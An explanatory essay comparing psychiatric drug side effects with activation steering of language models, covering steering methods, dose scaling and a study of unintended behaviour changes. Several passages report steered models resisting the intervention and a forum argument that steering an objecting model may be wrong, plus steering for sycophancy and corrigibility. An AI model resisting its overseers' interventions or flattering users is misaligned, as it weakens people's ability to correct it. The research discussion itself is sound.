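# What the side effects of psychiatric drugs suggest about steering language models from the inside

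## How psychiatric drugs and steering vectors act

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a fixed set of numbers to the values the model computes as it processes text. This can make its answers more flattering or more cautious, or make them keep returning to a topic such as weddings. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, don't change. Psychiatric drugs also act on a running system. They alter chemical signalling between brain cells, and they seldom alter only the signals the prescriber meant to change. Drug researchers have spent decades studying the consequences, including harm at high doses, effects that fade with use, and problems when a patient stops. Steering in its present form dates from about 2023, and the people who use it face several of the same questions with far less experience.

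### Receptors, drugs and side effects

A nerve cell signals to its neighbour by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter, such as dopamine, serotonin or histamine, into the narrow gap between them. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell whose shape fits it, and this changes the cell's activity. Most neurotransmitters have several types of receptor, with names like dopamine D2 or serotonin 5-HT2A. A receptor type can do different jobs in different parts of the brain.

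Many psychiatric drugs bind to these receptors directly. An agonist activates the receptor, and a partial agonist does so more weakly. An antagonist binds and keeps the neurotransmitter out. *A Pharmacological Primer of Biased Agonism* gives the competitive antagonist as the standard example. It has no effect of its own on the receptor, and a high enough concentration of agonist will displace it. Such a drug can only reduce signalling that is already happening.

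Olanzapine, an antipsychotic sold as Zyprexa for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, is a useful example because it blocks many receptors at once. A drug's affinity for a receptor is how tightly it binds to it. Pharmacologists express affinity as an inhibition constant, Ki, which is a concentration, so a lower number means tighter binding. The values below come from the January 2026 version of the drug's US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*.

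| Receptor | Ki (nanomolar) | What blocking it probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Serotonin 5-HT2A | 4 | may contribute to the benefit |
| Histamine H1 | 7 | weight gain |
| Serotonin 5-HT2C | 11 | weight gain |
| Dopamine D1 to D4 | 11–31 | D2: relief of psychosis, raised prolactin |
| Adrenergic α1 | 19 | low blood pressure on standing up |
| Muscarinic M1 to M5 | 32–132 | dry mouth, constipation |

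Antipsychotics as a class act mainly by blocking the dopamine D2 receptor, yet olanzapine binds more tightly to the histamine receptor than to any dopamine receptor. Which receptor counts as the target depends on the prescriber's purpose, not on how tightly the drug binds.

How much a drug does in a patient depends on its occupancy, the share of a receptor population that it has bound, which rises with both the drug's affinity and its concentration. Researchers can measure occupancy in living people with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive tracer that binds to the receptor of interest and scan the brain with and without the drug; the fall in tracer binding gives the occupancy. *PET technology for drug development in psychiatry* (Arakawa, Takano and Halldin, 2020) reports that 5 mg of olanzapine a day, less than the dose that clinicians consider effective, already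 occupies over 90% of 5-HT2A receptors. The drug's benefit can therefore hardly come from blocking 5-HT2A alone. A dose too low to help a patient may also have nearly its full effect at some receptors.

A side effect is any change other than the intended one. Pharmacologists sort side effects by cause, and the cause affects what anyone can do about them.

An off-target effect comes from binding to a receptor other than the intended one. It need not be harmful, since the definition from IUPAC, the chemists' union, includes beneficial and neutral effects. Low blood pressure on standing is a fairly clear example. It occurred in 1,277 of 6,030 adults across 41 olanzapine studies, and the FDA label gives the block of α1 receptors as the probable cause. The cause of weight gain is less clear. In 13 placebo-controlled studies, patients on olanzapine gained an average of 2.6 kg over about six weeks,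 while patients on placebo lost 0.3 kg. Histamine H1 is the main suspected receptor, and *Preventing Olanzapine-Induced Weight Gain Using Betahistine* treats it as the key factor. The best evidence is causal, because betahistine, which activates H1, reduces the weight gain in animals. Even so, *The Burden of Antipsychotic-Induced Weight Gain and Metabolic Syndrome in Children* urges caution about attributing a drug's effects to any one receptor when the drug binds strongly to several.

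An on-target side effect comes from the drug's intended receptor, which also serves other functions. Dopamine acting on D2 receptors in the pituitary gland normally limits the release of prolactin, the hormone that prompts milk production. Olanzapine blocks those receptors along with the ones involved in psychosis. In trials of up to 12 weeks, prolactin rose from normal to high in 30% of adults on the drug and 10.5% on placebo. Blocking D2 in the striatum, a region involved in movement, can produce stiffness and tremor like those of Parkinson's disease. *The Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Gonadal Axis in Men with Schizophrenia* notes that these drugs cannot act on a single dopamine pathway and affect D2 receptors throughout the brain. A chemist might design a molecule that spares the histamine receptor, but making it more selective for D2 would not reduce its effect on the pituitary, because the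 D2 receptor there is the same protein.

Distinguishing on-target from off-target side effects requires knowing the drug's target. The FDA label for olanzapine says its mechanism is "unclear" and suggests that it could treat schizophrenia through a combination of dopamine and serotonin 5-HT2 antagonism. The 5-HT2 family includes 5-HT2C, and researchers suspect that blocking this receptor also contributes to the weight gain olanzapine causes. If blocking 5-HT2C turned out to be part of the treatment, some of that weight gain would be reclassified as an on-target side effect, even though nothing about the drug or the patient had changed.

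### What happens inside a language model

A language model writes by predicting one piece of text at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the steps. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is an ordered list of numbers set during training. In GPT-2-XL, a small 2019 model used in early steering experiments, each vector contains 1,600 numbers.

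The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received and passes on the sum. These running sums, one per token, are called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

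A language model's weights determine what each layer computes, and they are the same for every text. Its activations are the results the layers compute for a particular text. Activation steering changes the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Because layers add to the residual stream, a vector inserted at layer 13 becomes part of the input to layer 14 and carries forward to later layers, so one insertion can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

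Researchers discovered by experiment that this has sensible effects. In 2013, researchers working on word vectors found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen", as if royalty and gender were directions in the space of vectors. The linear representation hypothesis says that models represent many concepts in this way. Braun judges its strong form, on which all or nearly all concepts are directions, almost certainly false for today's type of language model. The weak form, on which some concepts are approximately directions, is enough for steering.

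### Making and adding a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two words. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added the resulting vector, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

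A single pair of prompts is a crude instrument, since the vector picks up everything else that differs between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the residual stream at that letter and averaged the differences:

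$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two versions of question $i$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The result is the same as the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. To steer, they added this vector at one layer to every token after the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the residual stream before the addition, $h'$ the residual stream after it, and $\alpha$ the strength. A negative strength pushes away from the behaviour.

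In a toy model with three numbers per token, suppose two prompts that show the behaviour produce the activations (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2), which average (3, 1, 1). Their opposites produce (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2), which average (1, 1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, $v$ = (2, 0, −1). The prompt showing the behaviour has a middle number one higher than its opposite in the first pair and one lower in the second, so these differences cancel. Using many pairs is meant to cancel such unrelated differences. A difference that is the same in every pair would remain, so if the answer showing the behaviour were always (A), the vector would contain the letter as well as the behaviour.

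Suppose a token's residual stream is $h$ = (3, 4, 1) while the toy model is writing. Adding the steering vector with a strength of 2 gives (3, 4, 1) + (4, 0, −2) = (7, 4, −1). With a strength of −1, the sum is (1, 4, 2). The next layer computes from the sum exactly as it would if the earlier layers had produced it.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using 50 new questions for each. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of being corrected or changed, the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at −1. Five other behaviours moved the same way. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the probability fell from 0.63 in both directions, to 0.60 and 0.56. Yet the sycophancy vector could have a striking effect on free text, so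 how strong a vector appears evidently depends on the kind of test. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller 7-billion-parameter model called it "a great idea" with the vector added at strength 2, and declined to recommend the diet at −2.

### Other ways to steer

Instead of adding a fixed amount, one can remove whatever a token already has of a direction. This is projection:

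$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. For the toy token (3, 4, 1), both dot products are 5, so projection removes exactly one copy of $v$ and leaves (1, 4, 2), the same result as steering at −1. Another token, (1, 3, 2), has no component along $v$. Projection leaves it unchanged, but steering at −1 turns it into (−1, 3, 3), whose component along $v$ is negative.

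A steering vector can also come from gradient descent, the procedure used to train models. The researcher measures how far the output is from the wanted text, adjusts the vector slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats, keeping the model's weights frozen. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a frozen model reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly, though each vector required a new search. The search optimises only for the wanted output, so it does not discourage other changes unless the researcher also penalises them.

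Sparse autoencoders let researchers find directions in a model's activations without first choosing a behaviour. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have numbers per token by letting concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the texts in which a direction is active and give it a label, such as "flattery" or "French text". The labelled direction is called a feature. To steer the model, they add that direction to the residual stream or hold its amount at a set level. They don't need to write contrasting prompts, but the label is an interpretation of a sample of texts, and the direction may also have effects that the sample did not show.

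### The 2023 papers and after

By 2016, researchers could make an image model add a smile to a face by shifting its internal values along a direction. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used small classifiers to push a language model's activations towards a chosen attribute. The steering methods now in common use date from 2023, when the two papers that gave the recipes above were published. Inference-Time Intervention, published by Li and colleagues the same year, shifts selected attention components towards true statements.

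In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues) named the wider programme. The programme has two parts. Reading means finding where a model represents a concept such as honesty, and control means changing that representation to change behaviour. The paper contrasts this approach with explaining models circuit by circuit. It takes the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through connections between individual neurons and another through patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Steering fits the population approach. Researchers can steer a model without knowing which circuits use the direction, much as doctors prescribed antipsychotics before anyone had identified the D2 receptor.

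These early experiments mostly tested whether steering worked, on models that are small by present standards. Turner and colleagues also checked for lost general knowledge, as did Panickssery and colleagues, and both groups found little. By October 2026, researchers were studying possible damage as a separate subject, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provided a set of tests for it.

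## What in a model corresponds to a drug, a receptor and a dose

Steering researchers already use terms from pharmacology. *Genesis Steering* (2026) presents its results as dose-response curves, and several other papers from the autumn of 2026 call a vector's strength its "dose". This wording suggests that what pharmacologists know about doses also applies to steering. Whether it does depends on what in a model corresponds to a drug, and on whether anything corresponds to a receptor.

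### The case for and against

Much of this debate took place in comments under a 2026 LessWrong post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, so the arguments are brief and informal. The commenter Fiora Starlight compared a steering vector to LSD. LSD changes how a person thinks by an amount that depends on the dose, just as a vector's effect depends on its strength. Someone on LSD can also recognise what is happening and push back. Other people welcome a drug's effects, like those who take Adderall for ADHD. Starlight expected models to sometimes resist steering and sometimes welcome it, and thought a model might even choose to steer itself. Starlight also thought steering a model that objects might be wrong for the same reason as drugging a person who objects.

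Starlight's example of resistance was Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recounts that turning up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Starlight recalled that the steered model often tried to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeeded. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* documents something similar in Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes returns to the user's question while the steering is still on.

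The objection, apparently from the post's own author, was that drugs don't carry information. A drug changes how certain components of the brain work, wherever they occur. No drug convinces people that they have a particular name, or makes them bring up rabbits in every conversation, whereas a steering vector really can make a model keep bringing up a bridge. On this view a drug is closer to a setting such as the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token:

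$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability of picking it, and $T$ is the temperature. If "tea" is four times as likely as "coffee" at a temperature of 1, it is only twice as likely at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature makes every choice more random without favouring any topic.

Some measurements in people fit this view. In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, methamphetamine reduced how much a surprising result altered people's rate of learning. The drug changed a setting of the learning process without adding a belief. LSD appears to raise a kind of temperature. Ruffini, Damiani and colleagues (2023), in *LSD-induced increase of Ising temperature and algorithmic complexity of brain dynamics*, modelled each brain region as a switch that is on or off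 and estimated how disordered the switching was. The review *From microstates to macroscales* gives the average rise in this "Ising temperature" as about 6.6% in 15 healthy people.

The shared word "temperature" is weak evidence that the two are alike, though. The Ising temperature summarises activity across the whole brain, while the sampling temperature acts only on the final scores, after the model has computed them. A drug interferes with the computation, and affects some cells much more than others because they carry more of its receptors. The temperature comparison leaves out this unevenness, which explains many of a drug's side effects. The objector also suggested adding randomness to the choice of which specialised subnetworks process each token, which would at least act inside the model.

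It is also uncertain how well steering can plant a belief. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a steering vector as raising the probability that the model gives to a concept, which is less than installing a fact. The LessWrong post describes a small test in which its author subtracted the activations for "hawk" from those for "owl" to make a vector, then asked Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). Steering could make smaller models answer "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent first. The author suspected that specific false facts are unusually hard to steer towards. The test used the simplest form of steering, so it doesn't rule out success with better methods. The objection is also stronger for some vectors than for others. A vector that makes a model more willing to accept correction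 isn't about any particular topic, and its effect is much more like a drug's.

Starlight conceded that many effects of steering look nothing like those of flooding the brain with a neurotransmitter, but called the idea of a single correct analogy "somewhat silly", since each offers different insights. That seems right, provided each is used only where it applies. The drug comparison raises good questions about strength and unwanted effects, but it may mislead about resistance. Someone fighting the effects of LSD usually knows they have taken it, whereas the objector suspected that larger Gemma models simply store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which would let them withstand a vector without detecting it.

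### Part by part

| In drug treatment | Nearest thing in a model | Is it a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Steering vector | Partly |
| Receptor | Whatever later layers compute from the vector | No |
| Dose | Strength, relative to the size of the activations | Yes, but without a common unit |
| Route | The layer and tokens that receive the vector | Partly |
| Clearance | Switching the addition off | No, since nothing decays |
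| Adaptation | Further training | Not while the weights are fixed |

A drug is foreign to the brain, while researchers usually build a steering vector from the model's own activations. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the brain's own chemical signals look like steering vectors that the brain has learned to use in response to events. An added vector would then resemble an agonist. Projecting out a direction is more like using an antagonist, because it can only remove what is already there. The likeness isn't exact, because enough agonist will displace a competitive antagonist, while projection removes all of a direction however strong it is.

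The comparison breaks down at the receptor. Chemists can isolate a receptor and measure a drug's affinity for it, so the FDA's label for olanzapine can list affinities receptor by receptor. Nothing in a model corresponds to that list. Every later layer reads the residual stream, and each component responds according to how much the steering vector overlaps with its input weights. In the three-number toy model, the steering vector was (2, 0, −1). A component with weights (1, 0, 0) receives a change of 2, while one with weights (1, 0, 2) receives 2 − 2 = 0. In a real model, with thousands of numbers per token, few components will have an overlap of exactly zero. Those that don't respond directly will still receive the output of others that did.

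One could try to make a list anyway, by measuring how similar a steering vector's direction is to those of the vectors for other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested this on 67 behaviours in three models. Similarity of direction explained at most 23% of the variation in how much steering one behaviour changed another. The effects were also often asymmetric, so that steering behaviour A strengthened B while steering B weakened A. Similarity alone can't explain that, because A is as similar to B as B is to A.

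A sparse autoencoder's features look more like a list of receptors, but the researcher decides how many there are. A behaviour also doesn't necessarily have a single direction of its own. In 2024 the LessWrong user jacob g w found that several different steering vectors in one model could trigger very similar behaviour.

"Off-target" therefore has no strict meaning for a steered model, because the term presupposes a known set of receptors and a model has none. "Side effect" still works, because it depends only on what the person steering intended. Researchers can still draw a similar distinction by comparing vectors. Suppose a vector for caution also makes answers longer. If researchers can build another vector that produces the caution without the length, the length came from something extra in the first vector, much like an off-target effect. If every vector they try that produces caution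 also produces length, the two are probably connected within the model, as a drug's effects on psychosis and prolactin are connected through the D2 receptor. This second conclusion is weaker, because an untested vector might separate them.

The counterpart of a dose is the number that multiplies the steering vector, but that number alone doesn't determine how much the model changes. Multiplying a long vector by 2 changes a model more than multiplying a short one by 2, and activations differ in size between layers and models. *Genesis Steering* corrects for this when it converts a dose defined at one layer for use at another. A nominal dose of 10 becomes 13.6 in Tülu-3-8B and 11.4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

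*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) goes further and defines the dose as a share of the residual stream. The method changes the activation of one neuron, whose output the model multiplies by a fixed vector $w$ and adds to the residual stream. For a dose $d$, it raises the neuron's activation by

$$\Delta a = d \cdot \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

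where $m$ is the median length of the residual stream on a reference passage and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$. The change to the residual stream is $\Delta a$ times $w$, so its length is $d$ times $m$. If $m$ is 40 and $w$ has length 2, a dose of 0.3 raises the neuron's activation by 6 and adds a vector of length 12, which is 30% of 40. Even so, a different reference passage gives a different $m$, and the same dose in someone else's software may be a different push.

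Steering at equal strengths can also have unequal effects. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered 25 models towards expressions of pain, with strengths scaled to be comparable. Some models collapsed at a strength of 1, others only at 2 or 3. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) matches doses by their effect instead. It rescales random vectors until they change the model's next-token predictions, on average, as much as the pain vector does, to within about 3%. Psychiatrists do much the same when they convert doses between antipsychotics, since a milligram of one can have the same effect as many milligrams of another. Matching by effect is the better way to compare two vectors, because length alone is a poor predictor of how strongly a model will react.

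Steering strength also has no upper limit, because a researcher can multiply a vector by any number. A drug can't occupy more than 100% of a receptor population, so raising the dose eventually adds nothing more at that receptor.

How a drug is taken affects how much of it reaches the brain. The liver destroys much of some medicines taken by mouth, for instance. The choice of layer has a comparable effect in steering. At the layer where *The Pain Axis* extracted its vector, the vector was only about a tenth as long as the residual stream, too small to matter, so the paper did not steer there. A drug in the bloodstream reaches its receptors throughout the brain, whereas someone steering a model can pick a single layer and particular tokens. *Genesis Steering*, for example, adds its vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then writes.

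Clearance and adaptation have no direct counterparts in a model. The body removes a drug over hours or days, while the software adds a steering vector at each token and can stop after any of them. Any effect that remains is indirect, through the text already written and the KV cache, which holds stored results for earlier tokens that the model reuses. Brain cells respond to weeks of a drug by changing their receptors, but a model with fixed weights can't change in that way, so it can adjust within a conversation only through that text and cache.

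### Correcting an abnormal state or creating an altered one

A drug's fit with its receptor doesn't by itself explain why blocking that receptor helps. Moncrieff and Cohen (2005) distinguished two explanations in *Rethinking Models of Psychotropic Drug Action*. In the disease-centred model, a drug corrects an abnormal process that produces the illness or its symptoms, as insulin does in diabetes. In the drug-centred model, it creates an altered state that may happen to be useful. For example, alcohol can make a party bearable for someone with social phobia, even though a lack of alcohol doesn't cause the phobia.

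Moncrieff and Cohen argued that psychiatric drugs work in the second way. Researchers had inferred the supposed abnormalities largely from what the drugs did, so the drugs' success couldn't confirm that the abnormalities existed. Drugs not claimed to be specific also sometimes worked as well. In one early trial, opium matched the antipsychotic chlorpromazine over three weeks, although two other trials found drugs of chlorpromazine's class better than a barbiturate. Moncrieff and Cohen (2006), in *Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?*, also noted that antidepressants beat placebo by about two points on a standard depression scale. Sleep, anxiety and agitation account for up to 16 points on that scale, and any sedative might improve scores on those items.

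Most steering fits the drug-centred description. Steering GPT-2-XL to talk about weddings did not correct a deficiency in the model. Similarly, if a vector makes a model more honest, that doesn't show that the model previously had too little of some honesty signal. The description fits best when steering pushes activations outside the model's normal range. A very large vector will do that, and a smaller one can too, because activations of ordinary length may still be a combination that the model never produces without steering.

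Steering could be corrective in some cases. Suppose a training run makes a model sycophantic and shifts its activations in a consistent direction. A vector that returned them to their earlier range would correct an independently measured abnormality. Testing for this would require recording the activations before the training run, after it and under steering. Another test, modeled on healthy-volunteer drug trials, would be to steer the model on prompts where it already wasn't sycophantic. A purely corrective intervention should do little there. Adding a fixed vector shifts those activations as far as any others, while projecting out the sycophancy direction leaves them unchanged if they have no component along it.

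Mainstream psychiatrists reject Moncrieff and Cohen's account of the drugs. Jauhar and Young (2018), in *Ideology over evidence?*, said that psychiatry no longer relies on simple neurotransmitter theories and now looks to neural networks and plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections. They also cited an analysis in which two antidepressants clearly beat placebo on the depressed-mood item alone, which sedation should affect less. Moncrieff (2018), in *Author's reply*, answered that results for single items are more open to selective reporting, and that the newer theories still assume drugs target the cause of the symptoms.

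The two sides disagree even about how psychiatric drugs affect healthy people. Berk, Stahl and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptual and pragmatic clinical implications of dichotomizing psychotropics*, say that antidepressants, antipsychotics and lithium barely affect the mental state of people without a disorder, while ketamine, stimulants and psychedelics affect everyone. Moncrieff and Cohen cite volunteers who became sedated and indifferent on antipsychotics. Berk and colleagues class such effects as adverse events, while Moncrieff and Cohen think they may be how the drugs work.

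Steering fits Berk and colleagues' category of drugs that affect everyone. It works immediately, while antidepressants and antipsychotics take weeks, apparently because the brain has to adapt to them. A model with fixed weights doesn't adapt in this way, so LSD was a better comparison in the forum debate than an antidepressant would have been.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab objects to the division between drug-centred and disease-centred models in *“Drug-centered model” of psychopharmacology doesn’t mean what you think it means*. A painkiller can act on the processes that produce pain without curing the injury, and Moncrieff counts that as disease-centred. So even if psychiatric drugs don't repair a defect, it doesn't follow that they work by numbing or sedation. Likewise, a steering vector that reduces flattery might act on whatever produces the flattery, or it might make all the model's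 answers curt. Aftab suggests studying the full range of a drug's effects without assuming how they relate to the symptoms. For a steered model, that means measuring far more than the target behaviour.

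## Measuring and predicting changes in behaviours nobody meant to alter

Before testing a new drug in people, developers usually check whether it binds to dozens of proteins it isn't meant to affect, because binding in a test tube can predict side effects in patients. Steering researchers have only recently begun to measure unintended changes on a similar scale and to look for ways to predict them.

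### From receptor binding to weight gain

Olanzapine binds strongly to so many receptors that studying it alone is unlikely to show which of them causes weight gain. Kroeze, Hufeisen and colleagues (2003), in *H1-Histamine receptor affinity predicts short-term weight gain*, measured the affinity of 17 antipsychotics for 12 receptors and checked which affinities correlated with weight gain.

Affinity for the histamine H1 receptor had the strongest link to weight gain. Ranking the drugs by their H1 Ki and by weight gain gave a correlation of −0.72, where 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly opposite orders. The correlation is negative because a lower Ki means tighter binding, and the drugs that bound H1 most tightly tended to cause the most weight gain. The α1A, 5-HT6 and 5-HT2C receptors had weaker links, and the other eight receptors had no significant link. H1 affinity alone correctly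 sorted 15 of the 17 drugs into those that cause weight gain and those that don't. A statistical method that could combine several receptors also sorted 15 correctly.

Data from seventeen drugs can't fully separate the effect of H1 from those of other receptors, because affinities for H1, 5-HT2C and several others tended to vary together. A drug that caused weight gain entirely through 5-HT2C might still have seemed to cause it through H1. But other evidence points to H1. Drugs that block H1 in the brain cause weight gain with long-term use, and *H1-histamine receptor affinity predicts weight gain with antidepressants* extends the finding to another class of drugs. HealthDay's *Atypical Antipsychotics Block Histamine, Increase Appetite* describes a possible mechanism. In brain slices, Solomon Snyder and colleagues found that two antipsychotics blocked H1 and thereby activated an enzyme in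 the hypothalamus, which regulates food intake.

Kroeze and colleagues recommended screening future antipsychotics to avoid binding to the H1 receptor. This doesn't require a drug to bind to only one receptor. Two of them later argued that disorders such as schizophrenia and depression involve many genes, that the most effective drugs for them act on many receptors, and that attempts to find drugs with a single target had mostly failed. Clozapine, for example, binds to many receptors and can help patients whose schizophrenia hasn't responded to other drugs. One of those receptors is dopamine D4, but a drug that selectively blocked D4 didn't work in acutely psychotic patients. The two researchers proposed designing drugs to act on a chosen set of receptors while avoiding those that cause harm.

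Some side effects of steering may also be welcome. Someone who wants a model to tutor children might be glad if a vector meant to make it more patient also made it use more examples and simpler words.

### The 44-target panel and its gaps

The best-known drug screening panel comes from AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer. *Reducing safety-related drug attrition* (Bowes, Brown and colleagues, 2012) explains that the companies screen early because an unwanted effect found late can end a drug's development or force its withdrawal after approval, as happened with fenfluramine, a diet drug that damaged heart valves.

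The panel has 44 targets, all with recognised links to harm: 24 receptors on the cell surface, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two hormone receptors inside the cell and one kinase, a type of enzyme that drug researchers usually count separately.

Maciag and Karamyan (2025), in *The Missing Enzymes*, examined how drug developers use such panels. They reviewed 3,849 articles and selected 85 that reported screening an experimental drug against at least 30 targets. Enzymes other than kinases made up only 11% of the targets screened, although they make up 31% of the intended targets of approved small-molecule drugs. Nineteen of the 85 studies included no such enzymes. Only about a third of the studies that tested any enzymes included angiotensin-converting enzyme, although blocking it can cause dangerous swelling.

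Convenience probably explains much of this. One contractor, Eurofins, ran close to 70% of the screens, and it sells a standard panel identical to the 2012 one. Researchers tested the six enzymes on that panel more often than any others. A shared panel makes results easier to compare, but many companies may miss the same harm if the panel doesn't test for it.

Regulators let companies choose most of the targets they screen a new drug against. The only test of this kind required for every new drug measures its effect on hERG, a potassium channel whose blockage can cause a fatal heart rhythm. Drugs that act on the brain must also be tested on targets linked to abuse. Rodas, Snyder and Racz, of the FDA, note a lack of guidance on how to run wider screens or use their results. According to *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* (2024), such screening is now standard practice, but the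 sets of targets companies test may differ substantially.

*Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* puts the usual panel size at about 70 to 200 targets and notes that interfering with a target may have little or no visible effect, because other genes or pathways can compensate. Binding is therefore only a warning that a side effect might occur. People who steer models can measure behaviour directly, at little cost and without risk to a patient, but they still have to decide which behaviours to measure.

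### Measuring 67 behaviours in three models

The closest thing to such a panel for steering is the list of 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They range from asking clarifying questions and using analogies to adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. The researchers tested them on three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B).

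They made a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, then checked whether the vector changed that behaviour in the intended direction. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 vectors passed. The behaviours whose vectors failed stayed in the study as possible side effects.

A behaviour can only change on prompts where it could appear. Empathy, for instance, is unlikely to appear when someone asks a model to fix a sorting function. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about documents, messages from upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

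They applied each vector at five strengths within a range that kept the text coherent, and generated four answers per prompt at each strength. This produced 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

The next step was to fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt. The slope of the line is

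$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\,s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength used for an answer, $\bar{\alpha}$ the average strength and $s$ the answer's score, with the sums running over all 20 answers. Suppose there were only one answer at each of the strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with empathy scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.8. The top of the fraction is −4.0 − 2.1 + 0 + 2.5 + 5.6 = 2.0, and the bottom is 10. The slope is 0.2, so empathy rises by 0.2 points for each unit of strength.

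The cross-effect of the steered behaviour on the measured one is the average slope over all 96 prompts. The cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Some vectors work over a wider range of strengths than others, so the researchers multiplied each slope by the width of its vector's range. In the example, the range is 4 wide and the total change in empathy is 0.8 points.

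The researchers tested more than 3,000 pairs of behaviours in each model. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, chance alone would produce over 150 apparent effects, so they used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

Even so, between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a significant cross-effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded a full point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of its policies raised the model's initiative, meaning how much it volunteers beyond the request, by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied widely between vectors. In the same model, the initiative vector changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

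To test whether any disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect, the researchers steered in random directions at 7.5 times the normal strength. Scores changed by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the typical significant effect. The control covered only six cases with one random seed, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

The scoring is a weaker part of the study. A second judge, from a different family of models, ranked the answers it re-scored almost identically to the first (correlation 0.93). But two language models can make the same mistake about what counts as initiative, for example. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings met the study's own standard for agreement on only four. The finding that side effects are common is therefore more reliable than the exact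 size of any one of them.

### One large pattern and many exceptions

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the cross-effects in all three models. It runs from elaborate answers, in which the model shows more initiative, gives more examples and builds up explanations in stages, to short, punchy answers limited to the question. Many side effects that seem separate are therefore partly the same one, much as sedation can shift several items on a depression scale at once.

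Two checks suggest that the pattern didn't come from the judge simply giving longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. In unsteered answers, the largest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance in scores. In steered answers, the pattern remained after the scores were adjusted for answer length. Steering evidently changes how much the model elaborates, and the added content then raises several scores.

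Checking only for elaboration is not enough, though. Roughly half of the significant cross-effects kept most of their strength after the researchers removed the elaboration pattern. In Qwen, much of the effect on safety behaviours came from that pattern, but in the two Gemma models most of it came from what remained. A vector could therefore change a Gemma model's safety behaviours while barely changing the length and detail of its answers.

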